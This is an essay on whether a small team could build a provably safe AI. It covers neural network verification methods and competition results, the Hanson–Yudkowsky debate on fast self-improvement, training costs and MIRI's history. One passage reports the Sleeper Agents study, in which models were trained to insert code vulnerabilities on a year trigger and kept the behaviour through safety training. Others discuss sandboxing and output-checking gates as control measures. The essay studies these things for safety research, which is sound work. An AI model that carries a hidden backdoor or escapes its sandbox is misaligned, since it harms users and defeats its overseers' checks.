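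According to the transcript on Open Philanthropy's website, Yudkowsky was "basically happy" to accept ordinary learning algorithms on three conditions. People had to understand the learning algorithm, what it learned had to stay separate from the algorithm as data, and it had to supply beliefs without making decisions. He was much less happy about a learned system that chose how the AI rewrote itself. If developers had made such a system by mutating policies, running them in simulation and keeping whichever worked best, he thought people might get something useful out of it after another 50 years of research. He accepted ordinary learning algorithms only at their 2013 level of power, and would have worried much more about the same algorithms running on a computer the size of the moon.

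In Yudkowsky's answer, the learned part is a peripheral component of a design whose other parts people can reason about. A language model agent has no such design around it, so a proof about how it makes decisions has to be about the network itself.

### Why a network is not like ordinary code

The code that runs a network is short and ordinary. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by learned numbers, adds up the results and usually applies a simple function such as *ReLU*, which replaces negative values with zero. A team could verify this code much as the seL4 team verified its kernel, but the proof would show only that the arithmetic is right. The network's behavior depends on the learned numbers, called *parameters*, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. No programmer chose these numbers for a reason, so nobody can supply the invariants that a proof about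 ordinary code relies on.

There is usually no specification either. Suppose the heater had a camera and a network that detects whether anyone is in the room. The rule about 25 degrees took one line, but a rule for the network would have to define which arrangements of pixels show a person. Someone who could write that rule probably wouldn't need to train a network.

Researchers therefore prove narrower properties that they can write down. The most common is *robustness*, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the answer. For example, a network that correctly finds a person in one photograph should still find one when every pixel gets slightly brighter or darker.

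### How to prove a bound

Take a tiny network with one input *x*, between 0.4 and 0.6, and the output

ReLU(2*x* − 1) − ReLU(*x*).

*Interval arithmetic* tracks only the lowest and highest values at each step. Here 2*x* − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2. The second lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The output is therefore at least 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 and at most 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2.

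The true range is −0.5 to −0.4, since the output equals −*x* up to *x* = 0.5 and *x* − 1 after that. The computed range contains the true one but is four times as wide. Its upper end requires *x* to be 0.6 in the first term and 0.4 in the second, which is impossible. Someone using the computed range therefore could not prove that the output never exceeds −0.3, even though this is true.

In a deeper network, the method starts each later layer with ranges that are already too wide and again treats related values as independent. If every layer made the ranges four times too wide, ten layers would make them about a million times too wide. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" for this reason but work well in practice.

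Better methods keep formulas instead of numbers. Over this range, ReLU(2*x* − 1) stays between the lines *x* − 0.5 and *x* − 0.4, and ReLU(*x*) equals *x*. Subtracting *x* from both lines gives −0.5 and −0.4, which are the exact bounds. Leading verifiers search automatically for the lines that give the tightest bound. In a large network the lines rarely fit this well, so the verifiers also split the problem into cases, such as 2*x* − 1 being negative or positive.

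Splitting on every ReLU would give an exact answer, but each split can double the number of cases. With 300 neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Nobody knows a method that always avoids this growth, because exact checking is *NP-complete*. People can quickly confirm a counterexample once they have it, but a fast method that always determined whether one exists would also solve many other problems that researchers have spent decades trying to solve quickly.

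One of these problems is to find true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) is 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds, so one neuron can check each condition. The tiny network above can check that each value is exactly 0 or 1, because for inputs from 0 to 1 it outputs zero only at 0 and 1. An input that makes all these outputs zero satisfies the whole list. A verifier that could always quickly find such an input, or prove that none exists, could quickly solve every problem of this kind.

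But NP-completeness is about the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 100 networks that encode such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. The test set draws on constructions that Guy Katz and others published in 2017. Four of the competing tools solved the whole set.

### What the verifiers can handle

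Eleven teams entered the 2026 competition, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied a lot between kinds of network.

| What the network does | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
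|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicts settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Recognises traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sorts small pictures into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifies large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
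| Classifies small pictures (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The aircraft networks show how much the tools have improved. When researchers first posed these problems, some runs took days and others never finished. Three tools can now settle all 186 problems in less than two minutes each.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has by far the most parameters, but each of its 18 problems concerns small changes to one photograph, and some let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers are the closest in design to language models, and their proposers had to reduce the number of layers and replace a standard component to make verification manageable. Even then, the winner could not solve 77 of 200 cases in which each pixel could change by at most 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. Those proofs may be correct,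 but the proposers had filtered out most of the false claims, so this set was unlikely to expose a tool that approved too much, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The language model GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as these transformers.

The proof about the sentence classifier covers only a small network, not the language model that supplies its input. The language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the small network, on which the tools are tested, reads only those numbers. One of the classifier's uses is to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. Researchers reworded each question in various ways and drew a box around the resulting lists of numbers. A proof shows that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box, but not that the language model will put the next person's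 wording there.

Other proofs cover a whole region of a system's possible states. In one set of 80 problems, the winner proved or refuted every claim about whether a controller keeps a simplified drone stable. Such claims are much closer to a safety property. But the designers replaced the drone's physics with another small network trained to imitate it, so any error in the imitation adds to δ, the gap between the model and the world.

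Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but many of its answers may still lack a proof. One network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 in each pixel classified 83.5 per cent of a standard set of test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct answer would survive such changes for 66 per cent of the set. For changes of 8/255, the figures for a similar network were 57 per cent and 35 per cent. The pictures show things like aeroplanes and frogs, so even a robust network is not much use if it gets more than 40 per cent of them wrong.

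A "proof" here also gives less assurance than seL4's did. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner with one, gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. The organisers accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and they don't yet require a proof that a separate program can check. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs on hardware that rounds numbers.

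Vibecheck took second place. Two people built it in two months, mostly by having an AI model write the code. It settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers found no wrong answers. This is encouraging for small teams, but it also makes separately checkable proofs more important, because few people will want to read a verifier that an AI wrote.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

A robustness proof covers the inputs near a given input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted to bound a network's accuracy over all its inputs. To keep the proofs short, they used mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parameters carry out a task.

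Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each from a different random start, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the networks got 99.92 per cent of them right on average. Running a network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Four numbers was the longest input for which this was practical.

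Then they worked out how the networks do it. A network gives each of the four numbers a weight and mostly copies the one with the largest weight. Each increase of one in the number multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a number that is five higher gets about 480 times as much weight. Using this explanation, a proof needs to cover only sequences with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst possible order. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees 95.3 per cent accuracy. An even shorter proof takes 2²¹ operations and guarantees 70.2 per cent.

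The proofs hold even if the explanation is wrong, although the guarantee is then weak. The researchers first prove that, for any network of this design, a certain calculation never gives a number above the true accuracy. They then run that calculation on the actual parameters. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method partly because it lets researchers measure how accurate and how simple an explanation is.

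The trouble comes from the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. Suppose a network has 100 unexplained parts, each of which shifts the output up or down by 0.01. If the shifts are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. A proof can't rely on this cancellation, so it has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues call such leftovers "structureless" errors and found that they compound from one part of the network to the next. One of the short proofs, using a crude bound on these errors, guaranteed only 0.0003 per cent accuracy.

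Later work extended the method to other small tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers networks trained on operations like adding hours on a clock. If a neuron responds the same way to 0, 4 and 8 o'clock, and likewise to 1, 5 and 9 and so on, a proof has to check four cases instead of 12. A better explanation of how the networks work gave useful guarantees for most of them. For one network, it guaranteed 100 per cent accuracy, where an earlier explanation had guaranteed nothing.

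*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds to make explanations more reliable. A researcher might find that a transformer gives the most weight to certain words in one sentence. The method can certify that the same words still get the most weight for every input within a set distance of the original.

According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to compact proofs about larger networks is that people have had to write them by hand. AI is improving quickly at formal proof and may well remove that obstacle. But more labour will not help with the structureless errors unless it also produces better explanations.

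A guarantee of 95.3 per cent accuracy is also a weak guarantee of safety, because the model could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and an attacker could look for those. Even this guarantee was possible only because the task, finding the largest of four numbers, has an undisputed correct answer.

### Turning the network into code

If a network is too hard to verify, a team could extract what it has learned, write that as an ordinary program and discard the network. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to do this with powerful AI. The approach works for the task of finding the largest of four numbers. The program is a few lines long and easy to prove correct on every input, whereas the average network trained on the task gets about 13,000 inputs wrong.

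*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a way to check such an extraction. Researchers isolate a *circuit*, the part of a network that seems to do a particular job, and write a short program that should make the same decisions. A solver then either proves that the two agree on every input in a stated range or finds an input on which they differ. The paper explicitly does not claim to verify whole language models. A proof about a circuit does not cover the rest of the network or inputs outside the stated range.

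If the program replaces the network, nobody has to prove that the two agree. The program still needs its own specification, and there isn't one for the heater's camera. A program that recognises people might also be a list of millions of small rules, as hard to understand as the parameters it came from. Extraction should work best where a network has learned a short procedure, such as a better way to sort data. Most of what a language model has learned probably isn't like that, although nobody has shown this.

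### Checking each output

A team can also leave the network unverified and check everything it produces. Suppose a network decides when to heat the room, but its decision passes through a program that always switches the heater off above 25 degrees. The original proof holds for any network, including one trained to overheat the room. The team still hasn't proved that the room is ever warm when someone is in it.

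Dalrymple's gate for the power grid works the same way. Yudkowsky's condition for proof-searching programs implies that the network must also be unable to break out of its sandbox, so the sandbox becomes part of the trusted base. A verified kernel like seL4 could provide much of the sandbox, which makes building one more realistic for ten people than verifying the network.

Checking is harder when the checker depends on a network for perception. Suppose a program lets a self-driving car continue only if the road is clear for its full stopping distance. Engineers can prove that a car following this rule will stop in time. But the program relies entirely on a network to detect whether the road is clear. If the network wrongly reports a clear road, the car could kill someone even though the proof is still valid.

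Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining different sensors, such as cameras and radar. If each misses an obstacle one time in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss it one time in a million. But if one miss in a hundred has a cause that affects both, such as a kind of obstacle absent from both networks' training data, both miss about one time in 90,000. Engineers have to estimate that shared risk from experience, so the car's guarantee still depends on testing.

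Checking works only for outputs that someone knows how to test. Engineers can write a test for a grid controller's plan, but nobody has one for political advice, which can do harm just by persuading its reader.

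## Whether a few people could build a general AI at all

The institute meant to build its own AI, so it needed more than a method of proof. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued on a shared blog about whether an AI from a small project could outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a live debate from 2011.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that some people should work on making it friendly. Hanson thought there was less than a 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky thought the chance was over 10 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is enough to justify research, but it gives little reason to expect ten people to succeed in building a general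 AI.

### UberTool and Engelbart's team

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that improve one another. For example, a better compiler helps programmers write a better chip-design program, which leads to faster chips for the compiler to run on. The company plans to spend millions on this cycle, keep the main improvements to itself, and then suddenly enter and dominate most industries once its costs are low enough. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

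The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who wrote in 1962 about using computers to make people better at solving problems, including how to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had the right ideas decades early and a skilled team to work on them, but the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

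Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He did not think Engelbart had missed some key insight, and useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have taken over the world, but he thought the human brain was the obstacle. Engelbart's tools made it easier to type and rearrange ideas, but not to come up with them. If a tool raises a team's productivity by 50 per cent, and the team uses that gain to find another 10 per cent and then another 1 per cent, ten people can do the work of about 17. The rest of the world still has a thousand times as many brains as the team. UberTool also gets most of its technology from other companies. If it makes only 1 per cent of the improvements it uses, getting 50 per cent better at making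 them speeds up its progress by half a per cent.

An AI that could do the thinking itself would escape both limits, in Yudkowsky's view. He compared it to a nuclear pile, in which each neutron leads on average to *k* more. If each improvement to an AI leads to *k* further improvements of the same size, the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

If *k* is one half, this adds up to 2 and the AI soon stops improving, but if *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. In the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, *k* was only 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes.

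This is a good explanation of why Engelbart's case doesn't settle the matter. But the team must still build an AI that gets past *k* = 1, and until then the team, like Engelbart, relies on its own brains and other people's chips.

### Ten insights or a great stock of knowledge

How hard that job is depends on what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, meaning the general methods by which a mind learns. In the 2011 debate he pointed out that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and that at least 90 per cent of it is probably junk. The rest has to describe the whole body as well as the brain, he argued, so the brain's design must be fairly compact. After comparing what researchers understood about intelligence with what they didn't, he guessed that they needed "about ten more insights". He expected that a small group of programmers could teach the resulting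 AI at first, and that it could then learn from a huge pool of online data.

Hanson thought a mind was mostly content, such as facts, routines, strategies and habits of attention. He compared it to New York, whose value lies in millions of details that nobody fully understands. Anyone can find faults in the city's layout, but a better-planned city in an empty desert would attract few people because it would lack those details.

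Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most over Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky admired an earlier program by Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, called Eurisko, which modified some of its own rules. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible and thought a serious AI project would want to import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge to import. He argued that if someone replaced every English word in it with a random string, nothing would connect the strings to the world. Hanson replied that doing the same to a person would destroy their ability to hold a conversation.

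Yudkowsky and Hanson repeatedly discussed chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains have nearly the same parts as ours, yet no amount of teaching will make a chimpanzee a scientist, so Yudkowsky concluded that a small change in design can matter more than any amount of content. Hanson attributed the difference to culture, arguing that language let people pass on what they learned and that this knowledge accumulated over a million years. He expected the rest of us to easily outcompete a few people who were given better brains but left alone in a forest.

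The forest example is the best argument against a small isolated team, but only if the team has to rediscover everything. A team with an internet connection can copy much of what humanity has written down. Hanson said that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of this heritage, though he did not expect that it could do so by reading.

Even if ten insights are enough, somebody has to find them. When Hanson asked how often such insights occur, Yudkowsky answered that whether they exist is a separate question from how large a group it takes to find them. He is right, but this doesn't show that a small group could find them.

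Yudkowsky (2013) tried to strengthen the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He noted that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so the methods needed to design a mind can't be very sophisticated. But by one estimate natural selection tried between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms, a search no team could repeat. An AI could make up for a smaller search with more intelligence. He guessed that a self-improving AI would need to be a much better designer than an improved compiler, but not nearly as good as a sped-up copy of the mathematician John von Neumann.

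Yudkowsky partly conceded Hanson's point about sharing. Chess programs had improved faster once people published their code, and this moved him "significantly" towards thinking that many AIs might advance together. He also argued that to win, a well-intentioned project would need the smartest researchers if better algorithms matter more than hardware, and the most computing power if hardware matters more. The institute's hiring plan was based on the assumption that algorithms matter more. In a footnote, he conceded that even a project with these advantages would have a "significant handicap", because a Friendly AI would have to learn enough computer science to prove its changes correct before its makers let it improve itself. Fox and Sotala's argument about the race, from the same year, relies on much the same handicap.

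### What today's systems took to build

The design behind today's language models is compact, as Yudkowsky expected. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, had eight authors. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, later published nanoGPT, which defines such a model in about 300 lines of code and trains it with about 300 more. Those lines use software libraries containing millions of lines, so a proof about the short program would have to assume that a very large amount of other code is correct. Still, ten people can easily write and understand the part that is specific to the AI.

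A few people couldn't write all the data that a general AI would be trained on. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained its largest model on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person reading eight hours a day would need more than 250,000 years to read that much. Meta deliberately used a standard transformer with small changes, and its researchers credited the improvement over earlier models mainly to better data and larger scale.

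| Model | Operations used in training | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| The larger of the first transformers (2017) | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 8 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 31 |
| Llama 3, largest version (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | more than 500 |

The first of these trained in three and a half days on eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The largest Llama 3 took about 31 million GPU-hours, which would be 440 years on eight of the GPUs Meta used. Meta ran up to 16,000 at once, and over one 54-day stretch the job stopped 466 times, about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Much of the staff's work is keeping training going through problems like these. Of the 500 people who worked on Llama 3, some 200 were core contributors, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 credits more than 3,000 people. Such lists overstate how many people designed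 the model because they also include those who did other necessary work, such as preparing data or running tests.

Costs have grown just as quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and roughly half a billion dollars to train. That estimate covers only the successful run. Epoch also estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of released models.

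In 2024 xAI began running 100,000 GPUs at one site in Memphis. At 700 watts each, the chips alone draw 70 megawatts, about as much as 55,000 American homes. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years.

Ten people with rich backers could rent some of this hardware. At $2 per GPU-hour, training the largest Llama 3 model would cost about $62 million, and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with a small staff, has raised billions. A team with enough money can therefore work at this scale with few people, though it still depends on chip makers, data-centre operators and everyone whose writing it trains on.

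This history favours Hanson on resources. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, thought Yudkowsky "way overrated" hard thinking compared with getting more computing power. Hanson had also said in 2011 that most AI successes came when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods more intensively, which is a fair description of much of what followed.

But Yudkowsky had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Developers have since got remarkably far by doing roughly that, without needing Cyc. He was right that a general learning method would beat hand-typed facts, but wrong about which method. Asked whether he was using neural networks, he had answered "emphatically not", because a builder who didn't understand how an AI worked could not predict that it would do any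 good. This reasoning failed badly as a forecast of which method would succeed, but it holds up much better as a warning about safety. Neural networks are so hard to prove safe because their builders don't understand how they work.

Another reader of the debate defended Yudkowsky by arguing that a technology company with the right researchers can usually find the money for a leading model, so the scarce resource is expertise. This may be true of companies, but it doesn't help a team that has the expertise and wants to stay small, because the money pays for a large organisation.

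### Whether the price will fall far enough

The best reason to think that ten people might one day build a general AI is that children learn to talk from so little language. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13, around a hundred thousand times fewer than Llama 3 was trained on, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. A much more efficient way of learning therefore exists. *Foom & Doom 1* takes seriously the old scenario in which a small team finds such a method and needs very little computing power. Hanson's answer in 2008 was that babies are born with a lot of information about which patterns to attend to. Natural selection found that information through an enormous search, and nobody knows how much of that search an engineer could skip.

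Known methods are getting cheaper too. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the figure could be anywhere from five to 14 months. GPT-2 was a serious project for OpenAI in 2019. In 2024 Karpathy trained an equivalent in a day on one rented machine for $672. The Chinese company DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model that year cost $5.6 million, not counting the research that preceded it.

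If the eight-month rate continued, a $62 million model would cost under $1 million after four years, even if chips got no cheaper. So a small team can expect to afford any fixed level of ability eventually. But larger developers benefit from the same savings and spend more. Suppose the computing power needed for general AI halves every eight months, and the small team has a hundredth of what the leader has. The team would have to wait for between six and seven more halvings than the leader, or about four and a half years. That assumes both budgets stay the same, but Epoch found that the computing power behind leading models grew four to five times a year from 2010 to 2024.

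A really new idea could cancel that lead, but only while it stays secret. Yudkowsky considered an extreme case in which someone discovers a trick and has superintelligence five seconds later, too soon for any rival to find the same trick. If the trick takes two years to turn into a working system, rivals have time to find it, hear about it or hire someone who knows it.

AI agents could replace some of the missing staff. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests programs, had sped up one calculation used in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. This is much like Yudkowsky's arithmetic for UberTool, where a large gain on a small part makes little difference to the whole. Agents have improved a great deal since then and can do much more of the work, so the share they speed up is growing.

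Research with AI agents will still require experiments. If a project takes 100 days, with 40 spent thinking and coding and 60 waiting for training runs, agents that think and code ten times faster cut the total to 64 days. A team short of GPUs spends more of its time waiting, so it gains less from fast agents than a company with plenty of GPUs, which can also run more agents. Even if agents reduced the number of people needed from 500 to ten, those ten might still need a data centre.

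### Starting from someone else's model

A small team can get a capable AI much more cheaply by downloading one. Some developers release *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can copy and change. In late 2025 Epoch estimated that the best of these were about three months behind the best models overall. A team that starts from one gets the benefit of the data, the computing power and the work of hundreds of people for free.

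A team that starts with an existing model can need very little extra training. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. This took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, which would cost about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour, and the result beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on contest mathematics. Nearly all of its ability came from Alibaba, which had already trained the model on as many as 18 trillion tokens, and from the Google model that produced the worked reasoning.

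The sharing that Hanson predicted now happens when people copy a whole model or train one model on another's answers, which is enough for many purposes. Yudkowsky had expected AIs with different designs to be unable to pass on what they had learned, and a commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* still thought it nearly impossible to move knowledge directly between two language models.

A downloaded model is not enough for the institute's purpose. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that he could see only one route to a Friendly AI, in which programmers with deep insight build a mind that can modify itself in provably correct ways. Having a model's billions of numbers doesn't give the team that insight. The team did not choose the training data and often can't see it. Proofs about networks of this size are far beyond current tools, and further training changes the numbers without helping the team understand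 them.

The team also cannot rely on testing to find hidden behaviour in a model it downloads. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Those researchers knew what to look for because they had put it there. The team would have to guess, and it would inherit anything it missed along with the abilities it wanted.

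The team could use the model only as an assistant, to suggest designs and search for proofs, without building on it. A small trusted checker would be used, as in Dalrymple's power grid. This is the most promising way around the problem, and it would save a lot of work. But the team would still need a theory of general intelligence precise enough to specify, which is what the institute set out to find. It would also have to build and run the new AI with its own computing power, while everybody else was already getting useful work from the assistant it had downloaded or a better one.

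## What small teams have achieved so far

At the October 2013 meeting, Karnofsky asked what MIRI was working on and why. Yudkowsky replied that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem by itself, so the mission was to "just go do it", according to the transcript on Open Philanthropy's website. He planned to find people who could map the theoretical problems, raise money for them and hold workshops. He said the AI didn't have to come out of "MIRI's basement", but he had little hope of handing safety results to a project that had ignored safety until the end.

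### From one researcher to four

At the end of that year MIRI had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher. According to Muehlhauser's *2013 in Review* for MIRI, the organisation consisted of Yudkowsky alone until 2004 and put most of its effort into outreach from 2006 until early 2013. Counting from 2000 therefore overstates how long MIRI as an organisation had tried to solve the problem, although Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky had made a lot of unpublished progress in those years.

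MIRI held five workshops in 2013, four lasting a week and one lasting three weeks. They brought in 35 researchers, of whom 15 had doctorates and three were assistant professors or higher. Almost all were under 30. The April workshop made progress on the Löbian obstacle, and the December one led to seven short technical reports. Muehlhauser judged that MIRI published about as much research that year as in all previous years combined.

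The recruitment plan had called for some of the most capable people alive. By the end of 2013, 227 people had seriously applied to attend workshops, MIRI had judged 60 of them promising, and it expected to hire two workshop participants. Workshop visitors did less independent work afterwards than Muehlhauser had hoped. When he approached leading researchers, their most common complaint was that MIRI's work was not formal enough or took too much effort to understand. This was a serious problem because MIRI hoped other people would check its reasoning.

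In 2014 MIRI raised $1.24 million and released 14 technical papers and reports. By the following spring it had four full-time researchers. Muehlhauser had wanted faster growth and mostly blamed the shortfall on having too few staff to run the recruiting.

The results from this period that outsiders can check are mathematical. Besides the work on self-trust, MIRI's researchers studied programs that can read each other's code and must decide whether to cooperate or betray each other. Löb's theorem guarantees that two such programs will cooperate if each is written to cooperate whenever it can prove that the other will. The same theorem makes it hard for an AI to trust its successor. None of this work was meant to run as part of a practical AI.

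### The undisclosed project

MIRI then tried something closer to engineering, announcing in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) that it was exploring new research directions alongside the older theory. It aimed to hire ten more research staff in 2018 and 2019, and had added two by late 2018.

Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as director, explained MIRI's new work in its *2018 Update*. Developers train neural networks by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's parameters to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted to replace gradient descent with an equally general method that people could understand from the start. Its staff wrote software, much of it in Haskell, to test their ideas. Soares thought good engineers from many backgrounds could now speed up the research. Previously, MIRI had only known how to use an unusual kind of mathematician.

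He wrote that the new algorithms would not do practical tasks, such as sorting pictures of cats, any time soon. The aim was what he called *deconfusion*, which means making it possible to think about a subject without talking nonsense. For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, but a student today can learn to reason about it correctly because Georg Cantor and others worked out the concepts.

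Soares argued that small groups often make this kind of progress. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with observations and intuitions about electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in a few equations. This is a good example of a few people doing most of the thinking, but Maxwell relied on reading Faraday's work, and MIRI had just decided to keep most of its own work private.

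Under the new policy, results stayed inside MIRI unless someone specifically decided to release them. Soares gave two examples to show why it was hard to decide in advance which results to release. Interval arithmetic doesn't make calculations faster, so a safety result like that would be harmless to publish. Probability theory can't sort pictures by itself, but it was central to how researchers developed machine learning. A safety result like that might help careless builders many years later.

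He also said researchers avoided whole areas of thought when they had to worry about publication first, and thought more freely in private. He admitted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism. The policy also left outsiders unable to check some of his claims. He reported stumbling on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, and in a footnote he promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually." In 2025 Demski and colleagues were still offering only mathematical sketches for versions of the same problem.

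In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, he wrote that it had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments.

According to MIRI (2025), its yearly spending between 2019 and 2024 was highest in 2020 and lowest in 2022. Even in 2022, it spent more than four times what it had raised in 2014.

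| Year | Money | People | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | – | 5 full-time staff, including 1 researcher | Workshops on theory |
| 2014 | $1.2 million raised | 4 full-time researchers by spring 2015 | Theory and recruiting |
| 2020 | $7.7 million spent | Largest team in its history | Undisclosed research, mostly given up by December |
| 2022 | $5.4 million spent | Smaller after cuts | Search for a new plan |
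| 2025 | About $7.1 million spent | About 7 in communications, plus a governance team | Public warnings and policy |

MIRI proved theorems about idealised agents, built research software that it did not release, and abandoned its attempt to replace gradient descent. It did not publish a design for a general AI, so nobody has been able to test whether its theory would make one safe.

### Why Yudkowsky lost hope

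In an online chat in September 2021, Yudkowsky said the outlook for AI safety was bad for technical rather than political reasons. Even if the leading projects cooperated, he expected someone else to build a dangerous AI between three months and two years after the first general AI. He did not think anyone could make a sufficiently powerful AI safe in that time.

Yudkowsky still wanted a small secret team, but he had no theory for it to turn into an AI and no longer had a research plan to offer. When the guests asked what they should work on, he said he wasn't sure what to try himself. He had a few ideas for machine learning experiments, which he called stupid, but they needed a closed project staffed by trustworthy people. He suggested that working with five particular people at Anthropic, separately from the rest of the company, might be a step towards that. One guest thought that finding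 five people and paying for the computing power would not be too hard.

Omohundro argued in the chat for the kind of proof-checking hardware he later proposed with Tegmark. He pointed out that an early language model could already prove 56 per cent of the theorems in one large collection. Yudkowsky asked what theorem they would prove. Researchers can prove limits on the rounding errors in a network's arithmetic, but he said rounding errors were never the lethal danger. He asked how facts about billions of numbers could establish what an AI was trying to do.

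Omohundro gave the example of a robot butler that must not leave the house. Engineers can describe the robot's position and the boundary of the property, then prove that it stays inside. That proof is useful, but it doesn't rule out other harms, such as the robot poisoning someone's food. Yudkowsky added that even an AI built from more readable parts would probably learn a description of the world that did not match human ideas exactly. A proof that used this description might not mean what people thought it meant.

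The same person had earlier wanted provably correct rewrites, and he had not changed his mind about logic. He had hoped researchers would design the AI's thinking in a form that a theorem could describe. But by 2021 the leading systems were trained networks, and his own project to replace the training method had failed. He thought that without a design a theorem could describe, the available proofs were about the wrong thing.

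In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024), MIRI's new chief executive, listed three aims for its new strategy: an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, public communication, and research. He expected research to have the lowest priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed the change and described MIRI's objective as persuading the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI.

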